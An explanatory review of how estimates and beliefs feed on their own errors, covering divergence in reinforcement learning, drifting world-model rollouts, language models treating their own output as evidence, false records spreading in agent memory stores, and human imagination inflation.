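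Suppose the agent wants to value walking straight through the building but always leaves Room 2 by a side door. Its data then come from a different policy than the one it is valuing, and it never finds out what lies straight ahead. If it did walk straight on, it would leave with nothing, so the target for Room 2 would be zero. Because Room 2 is valued at 2w, the learning rule would move w by twice the usual amount, and w would fall by 40 per cent. Combined with the earlier rise of 8 per cent, this would leave w at about 65 per cent of its previous value after each walk.

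A little correction is not always enough, though. If the far door of Room 2 leads straight back into Room 2, each update there lowers w by only 4 per cent, and the agent needs two of them to cancel one update to Room 1. An agent that followed the policy it was evaluating would make enough of these updates, since it would spend most of its time in Room 2. But as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, w can still diverge if the agent updates the two rooms equally often.

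*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the triad of approximation, bootstrapping and learning from another policy's data to explain two results. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used the first two but succeeded because it learned from games its own current policy had played. In 1995 Leemon Baird built a small example with all three, in which the estimates grew without limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the simplest temporal-difference method is guaranteed to converge when the values are linear in the features and the data come from the policy being evaluated. It explains that estimates can diverge because bootstrapping methods do not usually minimise any fixed measure of error. As the agent moves its estimate towards a target, the target also changes.

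Baird's proposed remedy is to adjust both estimates to close the gap between them. In the building example, the gap is 0.8w, and this rule shrinks w by 6.4 per cent per update. The rule always converges, but it may settle on different values from the ordinary method.

### Divergence in trained networks

Programs often combine all three ingredients and still work. The best-known is DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of it three times on each of 57 games. They kept each reward between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100.

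The estimates did not grow without limit in any of these runs. But with *Q-learning*, the simplest learning rule, 61 per cent of runs produced estimates above 100. Many estimates exceeded a million and then usually fell back below 100. When van Hasselt and colleagues gave the agent in the two-state example a second adjustable number, its values also grew at first and then returned to zero. Divergence in a real network may therefore be temporary, although the agent can choose badly in the meantime.

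Another weakness of Q-learning is that its target uses the highest-valued action in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth zero, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates is 0.5 on average. This bias largely disappears if one set of estimates picks the action and another supplies its value. In a version with that correction, estimates exceeded 100 in 33 per cent of runs.

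Bootstrapping on an old copy of the network, which the program refreshes only occasionally, also made the estimates more stable. In the building, this would only slow the divergence, because w could rise to 1.8 times its old value before each refresh. Collecting more real rewards before using an estimate also helped. Larger networks were less stable, contrary to what van Hasselt and colleagues had expected.

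### How errors grow in a rollout

An agent with a world model can also imagine its steps. It predicts the next state, feeds the prediction back into the model as though it had observed it, and predicts the state after that. The resulting sequence is called a *rollout*.

Two things add to the error at each step. The model makes a new error of at most e, which it would make even if it started from the true state. It also starts from a state that is already wrong, and multiplies that earlier error by at most some factor L. So:

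error after n + 1 steps ≤ L × (error after n steps) + e

If the rollout starts from the true state, the error is at most e after one step and e × (1 + L) after two. After n steps it is at most:

e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e × (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

With L at 1.2, the limit after 20 steps is about 187e. A model that misplaces an object by 1 centimetre per step could be wrong by up to 1.87 metres after 20 steps and 73 metres after 40. If L is exactly 1, the errors add up to at most 20e after 20 steps. If L is 0.8, they never exceed 5e. A pendulum hanging at rest is easy to predict because friction removes small differences, whereas tiny errors grow quickly for one balanced on its end.

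With L at 1.2, halving the single-step error e allows only about four more steps before the limit reaches the same level. Lowering L to 1.1 cuts the limit after 20 steps from 187e to 57e. These limits are worst cases, and errors in opposite directions may cancel.

A robot can use a rollout to plan twenty steps ahead, take the first step, observe where it is, and plan again from there. Errors in the other nineteen steps may lead it to choose a poor first step, but they do not remain in its beliefs because it discards the rollout. If it instead trains on the rollout as if it were real experience, the errors stay in its estimates and affect how it judges the next plan.

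### Values learned from impossible states

Reinforcement-learning researchers have trained agents on simulated steps since 1990, when Richard Sutton introduced *Dyna*. After each real step, a Dyna agent makes extra updates using steps that its model predicts from states it has visited. This can greatly reduce the real experience the agent needs if the model is good enough.

Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, studied what happens when the model predicts a state that cannot exist. In their example, an agent moves around a grid towards a goal in the centre and cannot enter the border. A network that has learned that "west" moves the agent one square left will probably predict the same move beside the border, which would put the agent inside it. The agent then updates the value of a real square towards the value of an impossible one. The impossible square's value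 depends on its starting value and on how the network generalises, and the agent can never visit the square to correct it.

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, tested this on a 42-by-42 grid. They built the flaw into an otherwise perfect model and started every value at 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. Agents that updated the values of real squares towards those of imagined ones improved a little and then stopped improving. High values had spread from the wall to the squares beside it, and the agents walked towards the wall instead of the goal. Other agents kept learning because they predicted which squares could have led to a real one and updated only towards the values of real squares.

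Because the researchers planted both the flaw and the high starting values, the grid shows how the failure works but not how common it is. To test how common it is, Aminmansour and colleagues used three standard tasks, with models that had learned from 100,000 recorded steps. In two of the tasks, Catcher and Puddleworld, all three methods that could update real states towards imagined ones did worse than Q-learning without a model. In the third, balancing a pole on a cart, two of those methods beat Q-learning. An agent that avoided imagined targets by imagining only one step backwards still did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld.

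Letting the model learn from new data every 32 steps changed some results but not the general pattern. The researchers point out that a falsely high value leads the agent to where the model is wrong, so it collects the data to fix the error, while a falsely low value keeps it away from that data.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, had more success with imagined experience. Instead of a few long rollouts, their method makes many that last only a few steps, each starting from a state the agent has visited. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million.

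Their analysis weighs two sources of error. Longer rollouts add more model error, but they also let the agent explore what its new policy would do, instead of relying on states that an older policy visited. Let m be the model's error per step and p the difference between the policies, both measured as differences in probability. The rollout length k that gives the best guarantee satisfies:

γᵏ = m / p

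The agent should therefore use the model only if m is smaller than p. With a discount of 0.99 and m half as large as p, the best length is 69 steps. This calculation assumes the agent knows the model's error under its new policy. A more pessimistic version, which uses only the error under the old policy, never justifies using the model.

In practice, shorter rollouts worked better. For a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length from one step to 15, though single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still reasonably accurate, but agents trained on them did worse than those trained on shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. When Janner and colleagues ran one 450-step sequence of actions through the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread out and the regular rhythm of the hops faded.

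These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim by Jafferjee and colleagues that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states impedes learning. Janner and colleagues' agent also makes such updates, and they help it learn faster. However, its model consists of several networks, and it keeps collecting real data under its current policy, so its simulated states probably stay closer to states it has visited. If so, the danger comes from simulated states whose values no real experience has corrected.

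*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) presents a later method that estimates where the model is reliable and adjusts the length of each rollout accordingly. This is sensible if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, but if the model is wrong where its estimated uncertainty is low, the method will allow long rollouts where they do the most damage.

### Drift in learned simulators

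Many recent world models generate video, such as the view from a moving car, and they have the same problem. A model usually trains on true frames but must work from its own frames once it is running, as *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Small errors in those frames then give the model inputs unlike those it trained on.

One remedy is to train the model on sequences it has generated itself, but with real data as the target. The model starts from its own faulty prediction and has to match what really came next, so it learns to recover from its errors. If the target were also its own prediction, training would repeat the loop that causes the trouble, and the model would learn nothing about the world.

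*Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) compared two models with 193,568 parameters each, one trained only on states inferred from real observations and the other also trained on its own rollouts. On 64 test sequences, the first model's error crossed a fixed threshold after an average of 3.87 time units. The second model's error also crossed it, but after an average of 6.97, a gain of 80 per cent. The gain ranged from 71 to 150 per cent across ten planned comparisons.

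For video, the correction often comes from a teacher model, so it can be only as good as the teacher. It is also limited by the length of the training sequences, because, as *LongForcing* (2026) points out, training on short sequences cannot detect failures that begin later. If drift has a 1 per cent chance of starting at each step, it will start within 20 steps in 18 per cent of rollouts and within 200 steps in 87 per cent, so training on 20 steps misses most of the failures. *LongForcing* also found that its model's internal representation drifted in a consistent direction, as in Liu and Han's language models.

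*HorizonDrive* (2026) trains a driving simulator to recover from errors in its own rollouts. The simulator's image quality, measured by FID, held steady over 19 consecutive segments of video, while that of a rival method, Self-Forcing++, got steadily worse. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, so realistic-looking images can score well even if the cars in them have drifted far from where they would really have gone.

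Other methods shorten the chain of predictions. A model that generates many future steps at once need not feed each one back in, and *World Models* reports that one such model performed 44 per cent better than one-step models on simulated movement tasks. *Drift-Resistant Navigation World Model with Anchored Epipolar Guidance* (2026) replaces frame-by-frame prediction with predictions guided by anchors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists several remedies that help, including planning methods that periodically return to observed evidence instead of relying on one long rollout, but concludes that none eliminates the problem.

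Progress is hard to judge because researchers measure drift in different ways. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) found claims of stability for 40 seconds in one driving model and for minutes in other systems, but no shared standard for what counts as stable. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) offers one possible test, which runs models through many rounds of actions and penalises later errors more heavily.

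The survey also found no analysis of how fast drift could grow in the worst case. The formula with L and e gives an upper limit in principle, but L is difficult to establish for a large network, and e must cover every state a rollout might reach, including states where there are no real data to measure it.

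## Language models that read their own output as evidence

A language model writes text one piece at a time and reads each piece back before writing the next. This resembles a rollout, except that the model keeps what it has written. A few paragraphs into an answer, most of what it reads may be its own output. The model learned to predict text from documents written by people, who often knew things they did not put on the page. If a librarian names the author of a research paper, that is good evidence of who wrote it, but a model may be guessing a name because it has to write something, and the guess looks the same in the text.

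### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert knew.

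As a spectator, the model gives each box a 50 per cent chance of holding the prize. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts a win every time.

The model then takes the expert's place. It works out what the expert would do, gets 50 per cent for each box, and picks box 1 at random. If it now reads its own choice as it read the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

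P(prize in box 1 if the choice is box 1) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

The model assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same after picking box 2, but it will find the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion* because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

The model's belief about the prize obeys conservation of expected evidence, as the share of red balls in the Pólya urn does. The model becomes certain of box 1 half the time and of box 2 the other half, so its average belief in each box is still the 50 per cent it started with. But it forecasts a win every time and wins only half the time, so an ordinary record of outcomes would show the error.

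### Acts and their effects

The correction uses the *do-operator*, a notation from the theory of causation. Writing do(choice is box 1) means that something set the choice from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. The location of the prize causes the expert's choice, but it has no influence on a random pick. The pick therefore carries no information about the location:

P(prize in box 1 if do(choice is box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 0.5

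Once the model opens the box, it also has a result to learn from. The two ways of updating then differ by one factor:

choice treated as evidence: new odds = old odds × choice ratio × result ratio

choice treated as an intervention: new odds = old odds × result ratio

The *choice ratio* is the probability of the expert's choice if one claim is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The *result ratio* is the same ratio for the result, given the box that was opened. The result depends on where the prize is no matter who opens the box, so the model can learn from it, but the choice depends on where the prize is only when the expert makes it.

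Ortega and colleagues show the effect of the extra factor in a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That should cut the odds that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best to a third of their previous value (0.25 / 0.75). But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 when it is the best as when machine 1 is (0.6 / 0.1), so a model that also counts its own choice as evidence doubles the odds each time machine 3 fails to pay.

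Ortega and colleagues printed three games of twenty rounds for each method. Machine 1 was the best in every game. Of the three models that counted their choices as evidence, one played machine 3 in 19 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. Another settled mostly on machine 2, and the third found machine 1. All three models that treated their choices as interventions ended up playing mostly machine 1. Six games are weak evidence on their own, but the results are consistent with the predictions from the ratios.

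Using the do-operator correctly requires knowing what causes what. If a game-show host waited for the model's choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, the choice would be valid evidence of a win because it determined where the prize went. The distinction between the model's own choices and an expert's also stops mattering when the model has access to everything the expert saw. If its observations include the prize's location, the choice adds no information about that location, whoever made it. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the error to be negligible in many practical settings, where the model's observations already reveal most of the hidden facts.

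A language model is most prone to this feedback loop when it has to guess. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and happens to answer "Maxwell". It then reads its own answer as part of the text and continues as if Maxwell's authorship were established, perhaps adding details about Maxwell's other work. The theory explains how a model can come to treat a guess as fact, but not how many of the false statements that language models make arise this way.

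### Retraining on real outcomes

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method to remove this error. The model chooses an action, then an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what the right action would have been, and training makes that action more probable. The model is therefore never rewarded for treating its own choice as evidence. The expert has to be present during training because once the model departs from a recorded demonstration, the recording cannot show what would have happened next. They leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

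Douglas and colleagues found that the model does not need an expert if it can try its own actions and observe what happens. Suppose the model from the box example makes 1,000 random picks, and the prize is placed again before each one. It finds about 500 prizes and 500 frogs. When it trains on this record, it learns that opening a box wins half the time, which is correct for a player who does not know where the prize is. Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining removes the delusion entirely if the hidden fact is independent of the model's action in the new data.

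In one experiment, a player had to open a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the other five changed. The training games were played by experts who knew the whole code, so the lock opened as soon as they had flipped the last wrong switch. A model trained on these games learned the ten fixed positions, flipped some of the other five, and predicted that the lock would open. Retraining removed most of this effect.

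Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's predicted chance of opening and the true chance, on a scale where zero means no gap. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the model trained on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so the retraining mainly made it less overconfident. A model that had never seen expert games succeeded about once in 2,000 attempts, which suggests that the expert games were still useful.

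This result is compatible with model collapse, in which training on a model's own output degrades the model, because each game in the new data included an outside observation. The padlock opened or stayed shut regardless of what the model expected.

Retraining also corrects a related mistake, in which a model wrongly predicts its own future play. Douglas and colleagues describe a three-round game in which a player puts down a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who open with a diamond win, compared with half of those who open with a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore opens with a heart two-thirds of the time. This is a mistake because the model would always follow an opening diamond with two more and win. Its choice of opening reflects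 how the random players would continue, and they play worse than it does. If the model is repeatedly retrained on its own winning games, the share of diamond openings rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, approaching 1.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A language model is trained on text by both careful and careless writers, so it is reasonable for the model to predict another mistake after a page full of them. If the model generated that page, this prediction can make it more likely to produce another mistake.

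Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, adds the word's number to a running total, and reports the total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the seven in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

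The error rate rose as the task went on, although a constant rate of about 4.5 per cent per turn would have been enough to produce that figure. Sinha and colleagues measured the error rate by checking whether the model had added correctly to its previous total at each turn, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not count against later turns.

The models' accuracy might have fallen because the text had become too long for them, or because their earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length had some effect. It fell further as the proportion of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

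Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. When the history was correct, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell as the rate of planted errors rose, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

An inference about the writer could produce this pattern. Suppose a model assigns a 1 per cent probability to the writer being careless and getting 30 per cent of sums wrong, and a 99 per cent probability to the writer being careful and getting 1 per cent wrong. After ten correct answers, the probability of a mistake in the next one should be about 1 per cent. If two of the ten were wrong, the probability that the writer is careless rises to 36 per cent, and the probability of another mistake to about 11 per cent.

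Errors in someone else's worksheet would be good evidence that its writer is careless and likely to make more. But the model writes the next line, and if it writes what it predicts a careless writer would put, it makes the mistake it predicted. As with the bank run, the forecast changes what it predicts, so the results would appear to confirm it. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that models drift towards the personality of a writer who makes errors. Their experiment shows that earlier errors cause later ones, but not that the models infer carelessness from the earlier ones.

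The *thinking models* tested, versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering, showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because training by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, weakened their tendency to continue a text in the same style. It may also be because they worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

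The second explanation fits a further test, in which models without this kind of reasoning did better when they could see only the most recent turns. Hiding earlier turns suits a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but a longer chain of reasoning may depend on something many turns back. Prompting the models to recheck their previous totals helped less. Some Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of space sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes while rechecking.

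### A wrong number carried forward

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to a wrong total. In an October follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) studied what happens to the wrong number. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger of 400 records with its thinking mode switched off. Each line it wrote had to include the number of records processed so far, and it made no mistakes with this counter in 8,000 lines.

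Serval then changed one of the model's lines, at about the hundredth record, to make the counter 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number. For example, if the counter read 111 instead of 101, the model wrote 112 next. Each of the model's steps was correct arithmetic, so a score based only on the steps would not have reflected the error.

In a second set of 20 runs, the model received an accurate reminder of the last valid number before each new record. The counter returned to the true value in every run, usually at the next line and always within two lines, so the model could use an outside correction. The instructions to keep a running count help explain why it did not correct itself without reminders, since the previous line was the obvious place to find the count.

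How often the reminder appears may matter too. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, and within 200 steps the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When Serval added an accurate reminder at every step, the counter never went wrong. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the counter went wrong in 19 runs. When Serval gave the reminder only once, just after the first error, the counter never recovered in 5 of the 15 affected runs. In 4 others it recovered but later failed again, and in another 4 it recovered and stayed correct until the end. The remaining two recovered only briefly or had too few steps left to judge.

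The ledger also showed that errors can build up without self-conditioning. The model had to spot repeated records, and it wrongly reported new records as repeats 39 times in 3,740 opportunities after step 200, compared with once in 3,860 before. Overall, errors in spotting repeats became more frequent even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistakes in the history, although this analysis included very few errors. These results come from one small model and one simple task, and a model in thinking mode might behave differently.

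### Notes that an agent writes and retrieves

An agent that works on a task for days cannot fit all its text in its context window. Developers therefore let it save notes and retrieve a few when needed. A guess can remain in these notes long after the reasoning behind it is lost.

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (September 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues followed one such store over 150 steps. It started with ten records of a figure for an invented company, nine of them false by a single digit. At each step, a program drew eight records at random, asked a language model for the figure, and added the answer to the store. The store was *append-only*, meaning that records were never removed, so the one true record was still among the 160 at the end and the false share could not exceed 159/160, or 99.4 per cent.

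Two runs of the same model, Gemma-3-27B, show how differently this could turn out. At the first step, both drew seven false records and one true one. In one run the model answered with the true figure, went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps, and reduced the false share to 6.9 per cent. In the other it gave the false figure first, never wrote the true one, and ended at 99.4 per cent. (The runs used different invented companies, so the model was not giving two answers to the same prompt.)

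The same split appeared across 220 runs with five models. Only 3.6 per cent of runs ended with a false share between 31 and 51 per cent, compared with the 20.6 per cent expected from an even spread. Most of the rest ended close to one extreme or the other, and 79 per cent ended mostly false. The average false share therefore describes almost no individual run.

### The chance of copying a false record

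Write f for the false share, n for the number of records, and g for the probability that the next record is false. Then:

expected change in f = (g − f) / (n + 1)

This is the Pólya urn rule, except that a language model chooses the new ball. If the model copied one of the eight records at random, g would equal f, and the false share could settle anywhere. If it ignored the records and gave the false answer at a fixed rate, f would move towards that rate. Chen and colleagues simulated a model that gave the false answer 30 per cent of the time whatever it read, and 113 of 300 runs ended with between 35 and 50 per cent false records. Almost no runs with the real models ended with a middling share of false records, because these models became more likely to give a false answer as they read more false records.

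Chen and colleagues measured this *copy probability* by counting how often each model gave a false answer after reading each number of false records from zero to eight. They then simulated the store, using these measured probabilities in place of the models. The simulation predicted how often each model's runs would end mostly false to within about 9 percentage points. The predictions were poor when the probabilities were measured on only three companies, so the measurement has to cover enough topics.

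The reported threshold for the copy probability is 1/k, where k is the number of records retrieved. To see how such a threshold can arise, suppose that only a very small share f of the stored records is false. A draw of eight records then includes a false one with probability of about 8f. If the model copies a lone false record with probability c, the next record is false with probability of about 8fc. The false share grows if this exceeds f, so c must exceed 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. With twenty records per draw, the threshold would be only 5 per cent, because each false record would turn up more often. Retrieving more records can therefore help an error to spread unless the model also becomes better at ignoring it.

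Comparing the measured copy probability with 1/k predicted the direction in which the false share moved in 39 of 40 runs with invented facts and 353 of 360 runs with real facts from Wikidata. This comparison does not fully explain where a run will end. With nine of ten records false, four of the five models tended on average to lower the false share, yet between 68 and 82 per cent of their runs still ended mostly false. Chen and colleagues say they have not derived where the dividing line between the two outcomes lies.

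Prior knowledge gives models some protection against false records. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models copied them 71 per cent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 per cent for those they knew best. Larger models were not safer. Of the runs with leading models, 85 per cent ended mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues had predicted that fewer than half would.

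How a store selects its records may matter as much as the model. Chen and colleagues replaced random draws with a common method that ranks records by similarity to the question. The proportion of runs that ended with mostly false records fell by 50 percentage points when one record in ten was false at the start, but rose by 7 points when nine in ten were. Many deployed systems rank records this way, so the figures for random draws do not show how often their stores end up mostly false.

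A model can also give mostly wrong answers from a store that still contains the right one. When 90 per cent of records are false, a random draw of eight records includes at least one true record about 57 per cent of the time. In a test of four models on such stores, a single answer was right between 13 and 23 per cent of the time, but at least one of eight separate attempts was right between 63 and 75 per cent of the time. Deleting old records could make the loss of accuracy permanent by removing the right answer from the store.

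### Early corrections count for more

Chen and colleagues then gave the agent a little outside information. At 15 of the 150 steps, the program wrote the true figure into the store instead of the model's answer. Only the timing of those 15 steps varied.

Corrections reduce the share of false records more when they come early. If nine of the first ten records are false, adding fifteen true ones lowers the false share from 90 to 36 per cent, and the model then works from mostly true records. Adding the same fifteen at the end, when 144 of 145 records are false, lowers the share only from 99 to 90 per cent, and by then the model has already given the false answer many times.

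Without corrections, 7 of 15 runs in the first experiment ended mostly false. The number fell to 6 with late corrections, 5 with evenly spread ones and 3 with early ones. Early correction lowered the share of runs ending mostly false by 27 percentage points, short of Chen and colleagues' target of 33. The differences between schedules are small for so few runs, but the order was the same when the team repeated the comparison with 220 runs per schedule.

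The state of the store after two steps predicted the outcome in 12 of 15 runs, and waiting until step 30 did not improve the prediction. Chen and colleagues first attributed this to the size of the store, since each new record changes a small store more than a large one. They later withdrew that explanation because, throughout the first 49 steps, a run could in principle still have reached either extreme. They do not know why the outcome settles so soon.

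### When a consistency check helps a falsehood

An agent could try to protect its memory by checking each note before storing it. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) ask a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the source text supports a new fact, and store the fact only if the average is at least 0.7. They point out that a check for relevance or novelty would not test whether the source supports the fact. If a text says that Alice graduated in 2012, a note saying 2015 is just as relevant and new as the correct one.

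The check was tested on sets of facts, half of which were false. With short invented texts, only 1.2 per cent of the facts it stored were false. With two collections of real conversations, the figures were 34.1 and 36.7 per cent, still well below the 50 per cent that would result from storing everything. In the first collection, the check admitted 29 of the 50 true facts and 15 of the 50 false ones. In the second, it admitted 38 of the 41 true facts and more than half of the false ones (22 of 41).

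Chen and colleagues found that a consistency check, which admitted new records by majority agreement, could make matters worse. The check helped or made no difference when the store began with few false records. When 90 per cent of the initial records were false, every model ended with about 99.3 per cent false records. Because the false figure matched most of the existing records, the check admitted it and rejected the true one. Without the check, some models would have gradually diluted the errors with correct answers.

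The two results are compatible because the checks compared new facts with different things.

| Study | What the check relied on | False share without the check | False share with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li, invented texts | The source text | 50% | 1.2% |
| Zhang and Li, real conversations | A memory that already held the true facts | 50% | 34.1% and 36.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agreement with a mostly false store | Varied by run, from about 7% to 99.4% | About 99.3% |

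For the real conversations, Zhang and Li put the correct version of each fact into the agent's memory before the test began, and the check then searched that memory for support. This fairly tested whether the check could recognise a contradiction, but it guaranteed that the memory contained the truth. In Chen and colleagues' store, nine of the ten original records were false, and the model wrote nearly all the later ones. Zhang and Li also presented a fixed set of false facts, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment each admitted falsehood became support for the next.

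A check against the source text relies on outside evidence, because the text does not change with the agent's beliefs. A check against the agent's own notes is like Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge. It can catch a stray error when the memory is mostly right, but it preserves an error that has already spread. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their result covers more elaborate checks, which weigh several signals or keep different kinds of memory separate.

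Labelling the records by source did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues found that such labels affected the outcome only when they were correlated with the truth. An agent could use the labels to identify its own notes, but it had little reason here to distrust them, since nine of the ten records it had not written were false. Source labels prevent double counting when the original observations are sound and the agent knows how much weight to give each source. They cannot supply a missing true record or identify which of the original records is true.

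### Rules that repeat a mistake

Agents also store records of what they did and lessons for next time. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent saves its own past attempts and reuses them as a guide. Suppose an agent searches an archive with the date in the wrong format and finds nothing. It writes down the rule "the archive has no records before 2020" and stops searching for older ones, so it doesn't run the correctly formatted search that would refute the rule. Chen and colleagues' store contained a true record as well as the false figure, whereas this rule keeps the agent from finding the true records.

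Sinha and colleagues examined agents' failed attempts at three sets of tasks, using attempts that other researchers had already annotated. They estimated that about 20 per cent of the failures in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The share was 33 per cent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent in ALFWorld, where agents carry out household tasks in a simulated home. In one ALFWorld attempt, an early note left out which objects the agent had visited and what it had seen there, and all its later notes followed the same pattern. In other cases the agent noticed that it had failed but, misled by its own earlier output, blamed the wrong cause and based its next plan on that. The percentages are rough because Sinha and colleagues judged from written descriptions and did not rerun the tasks with the earlier mistakes removed.

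The code-improving program in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* can discard such rules because it tests its lessons against raw results. An agent that wrote the rule about the archive would also need to test it, by occasionally running a search that would be pointless if the rule were true.

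## Imagination, selective reading and avoidance in ordinary belief

People do not record where each belief came from, and their expectations can sustain themselves much as an AI agent's stored notes can. They may think an outcome is more likely because they have imagined it, interpret unclear evidence as supporting what they already believe, or avoid situations that would prove them wrong. The evidence is stronger for some of these tendencies than for others.

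### Imagined outcomes

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who had imagined a Carter victory then thought that outcome more likely than the others did. The instructions determined which outcome each student imagined, so imagining it gave no evidence about the election. The likelihood ratio was 1, and the two groups should have made the same forecast on average.

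In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, one of the prestigious matches that end the season. But the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's season record.

Earlier work had suggested that explaining an event, rather than just picturing it, makes it seem more likely. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. The participants then rated that event as more likely, even when they knew it was hypothetical. One interpretation is that people who explain an event build causal links to it, and those links remain. Carroll tested this by asking some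 students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and found that explaining it did not increase the effect. He concluded that people were using the *availability heuristic*, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

A book chapter by Reynolds and co-authors lists six studies in which imagining or explaining an outcome made it seem likelier. In one of them, people imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. If availability is the cause, trying to imagine a hard-to-picture outcome should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues reported this in 1985. People who imagined catching an invented disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. People who struggled to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver,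 thought they were less likely to.

In a 1991 review, the psychologist Derek Koehler gave a different explanation, which covers both imagining and explaining an outcome. To do either, he argued, people have to treat the outcome as true for a while, and they then look at the evidence from that point of view. Roxanne did something similar when she assumed her tank was full and judged her gauge on that basis.

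Imagining an outcome can also be informative, just as picturing a room can help someone count its windows. A student who imagines Carter winning may remember a real poll. But a student told to imagine only one result will mostly remember facts that favour it, and would have remembered different facts if told to imagine the other result.

### Imagined childhood events

In 1996 Maryanne Garry, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found a similar effect on beliefs about the past, which they called *imagination inflation*. They asked people how confident they were that various events had happened to them as children. Two weeks later they had them imagine some of these events and then rate all of them again. Among people who had imagined breaking a window with their hand, 24 per cent became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not imagined it.

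Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy objected in 2001 that this could be *regression to the mean*. If people's ratings vary a little at random from day to day, researchers who select the lowest-rated events will pick many that happened to be rated low that day. Some of those ratings will rise the next time, whatever anyone does in between. Pezdek and Eddy found that low ratings tended to rise and high ratings to fall, whether or not people had imagined the events.

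Regression to the mean can explain why 12 per cent of the people who did not imagine the broken window became more confident that it had happened. It cannot easily explain the additional 12 percentage points among those who did imagine it, because it should affect both groups equally if they started out alike. Garry and colleagues made this argument, and it seems right. A harder problem is that some people may have recovered a true memory, since nobody knows whether the windows were really broken.

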